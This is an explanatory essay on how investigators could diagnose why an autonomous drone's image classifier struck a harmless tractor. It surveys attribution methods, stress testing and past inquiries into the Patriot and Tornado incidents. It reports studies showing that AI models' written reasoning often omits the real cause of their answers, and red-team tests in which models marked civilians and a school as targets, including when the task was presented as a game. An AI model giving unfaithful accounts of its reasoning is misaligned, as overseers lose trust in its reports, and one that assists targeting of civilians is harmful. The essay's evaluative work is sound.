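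Existing pictures can also narrow the list of suspected cues before anyone edits a picture. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by picking out examples that contain a suspected cue but have a different correct label. For the drone, these would be pictures of harmless vehicles with pipes. If the model calls them launchers significantly more often than it does harmless vehicles without pipes, the pipes remain a possible cause of the error. The comparison needs only pictures, correct labels and the model's outputs, so it isn't limited to text. However, it requires enough pictures of pipes, and any association it finds still needs a counterfactual test.

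The same reasoning extends to systems that choose a series of actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes analysing an agent's behaviour after a harm by generating alternative scenarios and calculating how far its actions served a particular outcome. That could help explain why the drone chose an odd flight path, if it had done so, but it has little bearing on why the drone's model mislabelled a picture.

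### Tracing the error to training pictures

Sometimes a model makes an error because the recorded picture lacks a cue it relied on. Suppose every picture of a farm vehicle in the training set came from an agricultural archive that prints its logo in one corner. The model might learn that the logo marks a harmless vehicle. The drone's pictures have no logo, so the model lacks the cue it used to classify tractors as harmless in testing. Neither a heat map of the tractor picture nor erasing parts of it could reveal the missing logo.

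Training-data attribution looks for the cause among the examples the model learned from. The classic tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It estimates what would have happened if one example had been missing from the training set. Let t be the tractor picture with its correct label, z a training picture with its label, and n the number of training pictures. The loss L measures how wrong the model is on a given example. Then

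change in L(t) if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters, and ∇L(t) is the same list for the tractor. H is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of this table, H⁻¹, estimates how the parameters would shift if z were removed from the training set, and ∇L(t) converts that shift into a change in the error on the tractor. A large negative result means that the model would have been less wrong about the tractor without z. An investigator would sort the training pictures by this number and look at the most harmful ones first.

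The calculation takes a lot of computation, since a model with ten million parameters has a table H with a hundred trillion entries, so programs approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a well-defined minimum, which may not happen in deep networks. A 2020 study by Basu, Pope and Feizi is titled *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) mainly uses a score that takes less compute, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The score is near 1 when a parameter change that helps with the training picture would also help with the tractor, and negative when that change would hurt. The paper then calculates which pixels of the training picture the score depends on. An investigator would see the influential photograph and the part of it that mattered, such as the logo in the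 corner.

In a simple linear model with only one training example relevant to the prediction, their derivation correctly assigns the whole prediction to that example. For a deep image network, they checked the method by masking parts of the training pictures and retraining. They report that it exposed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods missed. But users must still recognise what they are shown, and in the study with 200 participants, those who saw influential training examples gave faulty and sound models the same median rating of 3.

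For a small vision model, the investigator can go beyond the estimate by removing the suspect pictures, retraining the model and testing it on the tractor again. This would be prohibitively expensive for a large language model, but a network that fits on a drone is fairly cheap to retrain. However, she needs the training set, which may belong to a contractor.

### Following the calculation inside the model

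Researchers also look for meaningful parts within the model's calculation. They usually train a second network to re-express the model's internal activity as a large number of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. They name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly. Then they trace which active features contributed to the output, and suppress some of them to see whether the output changes. If suppressing a "parallel tubes" feature made the launcher label disappear, the investigator would have a cause inside the model to compare with her edited pictures.

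*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the published work closest to the drone's case, applies the approach to a model that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. An AI agent receives the five X-rays that most strongly activate a feature, with the active area marked. It then scores the feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a misleading cue, such as a chest drain or text printed on the film).

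Naming features in this way can produce the wrong name, as the tractor example shows. If all five pictures show launchers on ploughed fields, an agent or a person may name the feature "tubes" even though it responds to furrows. The area marked on the pictures may help, but the suppression test should use pictures that show tubes and furrows separately.

The best-known figures on how often tracing succeeds come from research on language models. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for the model and graphed how its features led from a prompt to an answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step representing Texas. Replacing it with the features for California changed the answer from Austin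 to Sacramento.

Intervening in the calculation produced persuasive evidence for one answer, but the team reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only part of the computation, and reading one could take hours. That rate does not transfer to the drone. A small vision model has far fewer parts, which should help, but its features may be textures and edges that are harder to name than a feature for Texas. No one appears to have measured a comparable success rate for single errors by such a model.

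### Asking the model for its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it could be useful for a weapon to do the same. Salmanowitz imagined a weapon that could report that it had not engaged a target because too many civilians were nearby, and another that could fire only if its explanation met certain criteria. Both ideas depend on the explanation accurately describing how the weapon reached its decision.

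Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. An investigator relying on the written reasoning would have missed the cause in most cases.

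The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Anthropic's tracing study found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path in the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When researchers asked how it had added the numbers, its answer described carrying the one, as taught in school.

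These results concern language models, whereas the drone's small classifier gives only a label and a score, with no reasons. The results would become relevant if the makers replaced the classifier with a model that handles both pictures and text, or added a language model to describe its decisions. The danger is greater in the second case, because the language model would be explaining another model's calculation and would probably mention the pipes for the same reason a person would.

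### Finding the step that failed

Before explaining the model's output, investigators have to establish that the model was the component that failed. Researchers have studied a similar problem, called failure attribution, in groups of language-model agents that work on a task together.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a task in which a program is given the transcript of a failed run and must pick out the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the program picks the right step. Agent accuracy is an easier measure because it only requires that the chosen step belong to the right agent.

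*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that later ones followed. It collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and step in each. The best method identified the agent in 53.5 percent of cases, but the step in only 14.2 percent. Knowing which agent failed, but not where in a long transcript, is of limited use to someone who has to repair it.

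Work since then has concentrated on improving the methods and how they are evaluated. *DCFA* (2026) says that existing methods often give shallow answers and do worse on long transcripts, and adds a map of how the steps depend on one another. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also has programs give reasons for their choices, which another language model scores from 1 to 10, partly on their agreement with human judgments. A high score shows that an explanation resembles what annotators thought, which is weaker evidence than finding a cause that the researchers planted.

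Programs can also be trained to explain errors, but the training requires many recorded failures, which a reliable weapon rarely produces. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses as a comparison AgenTracer, a tool trained on 2,500 failed runs with the faulty steps labelled. At one error in 10,000 engagements, an army would need 25 million engagements to collect as many real failures.

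These accuracy figures do not apply to the drone, whose components exchange numbers rather than sentences, but the definitions do. They can identify different errors in the same event. *DCFA* looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the point at which every possible continuation ends in failure. Suppose the drone's model mislabels the tractor, and two seconds later a final check that could have aborted the attack lets it proceed. The first definition selects the mislabeling, because correcting the label would have prevented the strike. The second selects the final check, because the drone could still have turned away until then. Engineers may well want to repair both the model and the check.

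### Why two explanations can fit one error

Suppose the pipes and the ploughed soil both remain possible causes of the error. In the training pictures, launchers had tubes and usually stood on soil, so a model could score well by relying on either. Its accuracy on similar test pictures would not show which it relied on. Engineers call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on such tests but behave differently elsewhere.

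*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) measured how different such models can be, using 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies were about 76 percent accurate on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Any two copies disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary pictures, but on 51 percent of pictures showing familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings.

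They found the same with models that examine photographs of the retina. The results of ten copies varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. A drone with a new camera, or one sent to a new region, also takes pictures unlike those used to train its model. An investigator who studies a retrained copy instead of the model that erred may therefore find a feature that the copy does depend on but that had nothing to do with the strike. One drone's error may also reveal little about a later version of its model, which can have a different flaw even if engineers trained it on the same pictures.

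*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows mathematically that when features are correlated and equally good models disagree about their importance, no ranking of the features can be at once faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete. Stability is the property to give up in an inquiry into one strike, because the investigator wants to know what the model used in that strike did, even if equally accurate models would have done something else.

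To decide between the pipe and soil explanations, she needs pictures for which they predict different results. The table shows what each explanation predicts when she replays four versions of the scene.

| Replayed picture | Pipes alone are the cause | Soil alone is the cause | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes, ploughed soil (original) | launcher | launcher | launcher | launcher |
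| Pipes, paved road | launcher | no launcher | no launcher | launcher |
| No pipes, ploughed soil | no launcher | launcher | no launcher | launcher |
| No pipes, paved road | no launcher | no launcher | no launcher | no launcher |

The original picture fits all four explanations, so a single unaltered error cannot decide between them, but the middle two rows together can. In the last column, removing only the pipes or only the soil changes nothing, so an investigator who removes one thing at a time might wrongly rule out both as causes. The launcher label disappears only when she removes both.

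Erasing a pipe badly may leave a smear that changes the model's output. She can guard against this by replacing the pipes in several ways, with straw bales, planks or an empty trailer, and checking that the results agree. Better still, she can use the drone's camera to photograph a similar tractor with and without pipes, on a field and on a road.

The model may have responded to the pipes because its training set had too few farm vehicles, because nearly every tube-shaped load in it belonged to a launcher, or both. Replaying the tractor cannot distinguish these explanations, since the model is the same either way, so the engineers would need to retrain it. They could train ten copies on the original pictures, ten with more farm vehicles added, and ten with more harmless loads of tubes added. Each copy would use different random numbers, and the engineers would replay the tractor through all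 thirty. If only four of the ten copies trained on the original pictures repeat the error, those pictures alone did not determine it, and part of the explanation is chance in training.

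## Producing rare failures on purpose in tests and simulation

Replaying a strike and retraining the model help only after someone has died. Engineers can also look for the drone's errors before an army uses it, when a wrong answer wastes only computing time. A model that errs once in 10,000 ordinary engagements may err far more often under conditions the engineers choose.

### Testing where errors are likely

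In the earlier example, one engagement in 1,000 involves a tractor carrying pipes, and the drone strikes one such tractor in ten. Testers who pick 1,000 engagements at random will probably see no errors. If they use 1,000 scenes of tractors carrying pipes, they will see about 100 errors.

The drone failed in 10 percent of these runs, which is obviously not its error rate in the field. Importance sampling converts one rate into the other. Let P(x) be the probability of scene x in the field and Q(x) its probability in the test, and let f(x) be 1 if the drone errs in that scene and 0 if it does not. The error rate in the field is

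Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x),

so testers can estimate it from n test scenes as

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Testers weight each error by the scene's frequency in the field divided by its frequency in the test. Tractors with pipes are 1,000 times rarer in the field than in the test, so each of the 100 errors has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about a tenth of that value. Testers would need about 1.1 million randomly chosen engagements to get the same precision.

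That saving depends on knowing which scenes are likely to cause errors. With a test containing only tractors with pipes, testers cannot find errors involving anything else. Suppose they take half of their 1,000 scenes from ordinary engagements. Errors on tractors with pipes now have a weight of about 0.002, and errors in other scenes have a weight of about 2. One unexpected error in an ordinary scene would raise the estimated error rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 480, and the testers would have to run many more ordinary scenes to find out whether it was a fluke.

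To set the weights, the testers also need to know how common each kind of scene is. If one engagement in 100 involves a tractor with pipes at harvest time, the true error rate is ten times their estimate. An army is unlikely to have good counts of farm traffic behind enemy lines.

Wrong weights do much less damage to a diagnosis. The 100 errors are real errors by this model whatever the harvest traffic is like, and engineers can compare them with the 900 cases in which the drone left the tractor alone. If nearly all the errors occurred at one camera angle, the engineers have found the second condition, which a handful of field errors might never have revealed.

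### Having a program search for errors

Often nobody knows which scenes are dangerous, so adaptive stress testing uses a program to search for them. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In their simulator, the search program chooses the chance events at each step, such as how the pilots manoeuvre. It receives a reward for bringing two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and a penalty for each improbable choice.

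The program searches for the sequence of events a₁, a₂, … that ends in a failure and has the largest Σ ln p(aₜ), where p(aₜ) is the probability of event aₜ. Suppose the drone mislabels a tractor after a single 1-in-1,000 event, such as a dust cloud of a certain shape, and also after three 1-in-20 events in a row. The first sequence scores −6.9 and the second −9.0, so the program ranks the dust cloud higher. The program can also use runs without a failure, such as one in which the aircraft passed fairly close, to guide its search.

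The method does not require anyone to understand the system under test, so it suits an opaque model. It gives engineers a likely route to failure, but no error rate. A later variant searches for situations in which one system fails and another does not. Engineers could use it to compare the drone's model before and after a repair and find some of the new faults that would otherwise appear only in a very long test.

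If a system is reliable enough, even a search program finds too few failures to learn from. In 2018 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind got around this by training a predictor on the failures of weaker versions of the same agent. They used the predictor to choose difficult situations for the finished agent, then reweighted the results. In simulations of driving and humanoid control, they found failures and estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing could. The approach assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same situations as the weaker versions. A half-trained copy of the drone's model would mislabel many farm vehicles, but perhaps for a different reason than the final version does.

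A search can also alter the picture itself. An adversarial input is one that somebody has designed to make a model err. The simplest recipe is

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇S(x)),

where x is the tractor picture, S is the launcher score and ε is a small number. Every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the score. A person may see no difference between the two pictures, yet the model may label them differently.

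Such a picture proves that the model can err, but ordinary camera noise would almost never produce that exact pattern. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimising for failures can find some that are too rare ever to matter, and can miss real ones if the search varies the wrong things.

However, an enemy can make a rare input common. In 2018, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues printed a toy turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle from most angles, which showed that adversarial inputs can be physical objects. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024) reported AI scholars' warning that adversaries could easily game military tools built on commercial AI. If the enemy starts putting dummy launch tubes on farm trailers, the input distribution P(x) changes within days and the army's measured error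 rate no longer applies.

When all these searches run in a simulator, they can only combine what its programmers put there. If nobody included irrigation pipes, a search will never find the tractor error. It may also find errors that exist only in the simulator, such as one caused by an unrealistic shadow. Engineers can check for those by photographing a real version of the scene, but they have no comparable check for things that everyone forgot to include.

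### Forecasting errors that no test has produced

Jones and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the risk of failures that have not yet occurred in a test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer 99 times may get a dangerous one on the hundredth. For each question, the team measured the probability of the dangerous answer, even when the model never gave it. They looked at how the highest probability grew as they asked more questions.

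Each time the number of questions increased tenfold, −ln p for the most dangerous question shrank by a roughly constant factor. The team could therefore plot −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of questions, fit a straight line to the ten highest values from a small test, and extend the line.

The drone's classifier always gives the same picture the same score, so its launcher score would have to replace p. Suppose the drone strikes when the score exceeds 0.5, and engineers test it on 1,000 pictures of harmless vehicles. One picture in 100 scores at least 0.02, and one in 1,000 scores at least 0.10. The table extends the pattern.

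| One harmless vehicle in … | scores at least | −ln of that score | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 3.91 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 2.30 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 1.36 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 0.80 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.47 | forecast |

The line crosses 0.5 at about one vehicle in 180,000, so the engineers could forecast the error rate without having seen an error.

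Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They underestimated the probability in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72 percent. When they used 1,000 questions about dangerous substances to forecast how often questions would cross a threshold, they were typically off by a factor of about six. With an error of that size, the drone's true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in a million.

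These figures come from language models, and a classifier's scores may not follow the same line. The team also kept the test and the later use alike in everything but size. If the drone errs only on a type of trailer found in one district, and the 1,000 test pictures come from elsewhere, the ten highest scores will not reveal the problem. The method still helps with diagnosis because engineers can use it to find which harmless vehicles came closest to being struck, and those are the pictures to edit and replay first.

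### Current models and battlefield pictures

The most recent published attempt to provoke targeting errors used general-purpose AI models, which are not fielded weapons. In November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, tested 14 models from eight developers. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), the company considered such models too slow to guide live strikes and too demanding for a drone's onboard computer.

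Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three tests. In the first, models marked targets in pictures from attack and observer drones. Most of the pictures came from a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine that had almost 200 camera views and included soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. In the second, models reported whether people were visible in a drone's pictures. If a model reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model saw the results. In the third, models marked targets in real satellite pictures of Minab, Iran, where a US strike in February 2026 hit a school next to a military complex.

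Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that in the first test, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its replies and GPT-6 Astra in 6 percent. When the researchers presented the task as a computer game, the figures rose to 75 and 92 percent. These figures mostly measure whether a model was willing to do the task. They are not error rates, because the battlefield contained soldiers and armoured vehicles that a model could correctly mark. However, Vals AI reports that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. The second test also measured willingness, and most models continued after seeing casualties.

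The Minab test comes closest to measuring error, because the school was plainly the wrong answer. Each model had 32 trials with the pictures presented as real and 32 with the task presented as a game. The table combines figures from EconoTimes with figures for other models from Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report.

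| Model | Marked the school, pictures presented as real | Marked the school, task presented as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 44% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

By the rule of three, models that made no errors in 32 trials could still have an error rate of up to about 9 percent. The same models marked the school in many trials once they were told it was a game, so they may have avoided errors more through caution about the task than by recognising a school. Also, 32 trials at one site are weak evidence of how the models would treat other schools.

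The scoring also doesn't show what caused the errors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that the researchers counted a hit when a model's box covered the school or its point fell inside the building's outline. A hit could therefore come from a model that mistook the school for a barracks or from one that drew too large a box around the complex next door, and these errors would need different fixes.

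Even with plentiful data, it is hard to diagnose why a model's behavior changed. Albeu reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, chose a target in 6 percent of the satellite trials and Opus 5.5 in 92 percent. Vals AI attributes the rise to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how its models should behave. The timing fits, but the two models surely differ in many other ways. To test the explanation, someone would have to train copies of one model that differed only in that document.

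Vals AI acknowledges that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real military workflows. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, said that the examples were "very clearly" against the company's rules and that the most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluations should cover the whole system of model, data, operators and command, because a model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when people have to process thousands of its outputs under pressure. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, takes a step in that direction by having language models act over several turns of a simulated conflict and measuring how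 often they target civilians.

The results could apply to the drone indirectly. EconoTimes notes that users could have general-purpose models label battlefield footage, then use it to train specialised targeting systems. If the labelling model regularly marked tractors as launchers, the drone's small classifier would learn the same mistake, and its engineers could find the cause by checking the labels.

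### Near misses and human vetoes

Errors from real use that did no harm can supplement tests. Civil aviation already collects reports of such errors. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential accounts of incidents. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

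An autonomous weapon produces fewer near misses of this kind, since nobody reviews its choice of target before the strike. But an army can first use the drone's model as a decision-support system, with an operator approving or vetoing each proposal. If operators catch 95 percent of the wrong proposals, the army will record 19 vetoes for every wrongful strike, and engineers can replay the picture from each veto.

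Those vetoes are a biased sample because they include only the errors that operators noticed. Suppose the model makes 100 errors because of pipes and 100 because of ploughed soil. Pipes look like launch tubes to people too, so operators catch only 50 of the pipe errors, but they catch 99 of the soil errors. Soil then accounts for about two-thirds of the vetoes, while pipes account for 50 of the 51 wrongful strikes. Engineers who worked through the most common vetoes first would start with soil, which caused only one wrongful strike.

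Operators also veto real launchers by mistake, so someone has to check afterwards what each vetoed object was. Operators who come to trust the system, as the Patriot crews did, will veto less often, and an army could mistake the drop in vetoes for an improvement in the model.

After the drone becomes autonomous, engineers can use its log as a substitute. If the drone records the picture and score of every vehicle it leaves alone, they can examine, for example, tractors that scored 0.45 when the threshold was 0.5. This works only if the drone transmits the records before it destroys itself. The records also omit harmless vehicles that scored well above the threshold, because the drone struck them.

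### Linking a test failure to a real strike

After the tractor strike, engineers might search for failures and find within a day that the model mislabels tractors with pipes when the sun is low. That fault is worth repairing, but the strike may have happened at noon. A search will nearly always find some way to make a model fail, so finding one is weak evidence of what caused the error that killed the driver.

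If the drone's picture survives, the engineers can test whether the fault they discovered caused the error by replaying the picture with the pipes removed or the light changed. If the launcher label remains in every version, a different fault caused the error and they need to keep looking.

If the picture is lost, the engineers can only estimate the odds of each cause. Suppose they have found three failure modes and, after reweighting for farmland in that season, expect them to cause 6, 3 and 1 errors per 100,000 engagements. If these are the only modes, the first has a 60 percent chance of being the cause. If the engineers think that a fifth of the drone's errors come from modes they have not found, the chance falls to 48 percent. That is a good enough reason to repair the first fault before the others, but there is still about an even chance that something else caused this particular death.

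## Official inquiries into automated weapons and self-driving cars

Accident investigators have rarely had to accept a probability in place of an explanation. They could read the code of weapons that ran on human-written software, and after a self-driving car hit someone, they could read a log of what its software had detected from moment to moment. These inquiries have explained accidents well enough for engineers to make repairs, but no inquiry into a self-driving car appears to have found why a learned model misread a scene.

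### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. No Patriot missile was launched to intercept it. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that Army investigators blamed a computer failure. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, then checked the Army's work. For *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), GAO staff analysed the programs that tracked targets, examined the machine instructions that caused the error and repeated the main calculations.

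Once a Patriot radar has spotted a Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next, and the radar looks only in that area of sky, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time since the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endlessly many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short, and the value it used was

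0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰).

That is too small by about 9.54 × 10⁻⁸. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the accumulated error was

3,600,000 × 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A Scud travelling at 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives, covers about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table lists the shift as 687 metres, which implies a speed of 2,000 metres per second, or nearly 4,500 miles per hour. Either distance is more than enough for the system to lose the Scud. Israeli data had shown the range gate shifting by 20 percent after eight hours, and the Army office in charge of the Patriot said the system would lose a Scud when the shift reached 50 percent. At a steady rate, the shift would reach that level after 20 hours.

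In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out a gap in the arithmetical explanation. Tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time shown by the clock. If both clock readings were slow by the same proportion, the error would almost entirely cancel. For pulses one second apart, the computer would misplace the Scud by less than two millimetres.

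Skeel inquired further and found why the error had not cancelled. When programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, leaving the whole 0.34-second error. This incomplete change made a harmless rounding error dangerous, which is the kind of bad fix Littlewood and Strigini warned about.

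The Army could prevent a recurrence without knowing any of this. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The Army also released a software correction on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. On 21 February the Army warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery that long.

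Investigators had no recording from the battery at Dhahran. According to GAO, the Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had declined to use portable ones for fear of shutting the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Army learned of the drift from those recordings two weeks before the attack. The missing recording mattered little at Dhahran, because anyone with the code and the battery's running time could recalculate the error. The drone's calculation, however, depends on its picture of the tractor, which consists of perhaps a million numbers that no witness could supply from memory.

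### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The two shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq were harder to explain, although investigators had more records. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot's crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no answer and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

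The British board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq was known to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. They had not loaded the codes for one type of IFF signal, and the Tornado's equipment for answering the other type was not working. Had the crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

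According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the failure of its IFF equipment and concluded that the Patriot's crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry also identified the failed component, but it went on to examine why the Patriot's computer would classify a descending aircraft sending no IFF signal as a missile. Its findings pointed to a fix on the American side, since tighter classification criteria might have prevented the shootdown even with the Tornado's IFF broken.

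The board never established exactly why the IFF had failed. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there was no firm evidence that it had answered a signal during the mission. A power failure was the most likely explanation, and the board found that some power failures might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The head of the RAF's Strike Command therefore recommended changing the equipment so that any failure would trigger a warning, and checking each aircraft's IFF after take-off. These changes could protect future crews even though no one knew which fault had disabled this Tornado's IFF. If the drone's engineers had narrowed the cause of the tractor strike to the pipes or the soil, they could likewise train the model on pictures that addressed both. That approach becomes less practical as the list of possible causes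 grows.

In the second shootdown, a battery in automatic mode fired at a false missile track and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Twenty months later, in December 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that military investigators had attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries.

In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with over 35 years' experience of the Patriot, describes how a precaution contributed to this death. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before a battery fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires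 at whatever the computer has classified as a missile, so one fired at the false track.

Hawley also suggests why the interceptor hit the F/A-18, although Scharre had described the reason as unknown. The interceptor used its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight. It searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the aircraft instead. This explanation fits how such a weapon works, but it is an inference, because the interceptor destroyed itself along with the aircraft.

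The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. In the public summary of its classified report, it wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure" in such incidents, but it did identify general problems. The encrypted IFF system had performed badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Poor communication between air-defence systems also left a battery "very much alone".

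The panel's remark about millions of possible observations, which Scharre took up, was about how often even a very reliable system can err. The panel's figures also show why trusting the computer was dangerous. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the computer recognised every real missile and mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so a crew that believed every alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. The Defense Science Board noted that the Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. The crews had brought habits suited to such attacks into a war with over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

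According to Hawley, the Army had plenty of warning before the two shootdowns. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, and later tests produced some of the same kinds of incident. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automatic control. The Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training. One of the lead technical specialists in the 2003 investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is judging his own forecast with hindsight, but the shootdowns were clearly not the first evidence of the problem. The Army had few accidents to learn from, but by Hawley's account it did not act on the near misses and test results it had.

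### Lohatla and the USS Gettysburg

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun swung out of position and fired a burst that killed nine soldiers. The military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a small pin that had sheared, according to South African news reports in 2008. Some of the first press reports had raised the possibility of a computer fault, and people often cite the case as an early example of a robotic weapon running out of control. A broken part could explain why the barrels moved, but public accounts are less clear about why the gun could go on firing once they pointed at other soldiers. The case is therefore weak evidence about software and no evidence about learned models.

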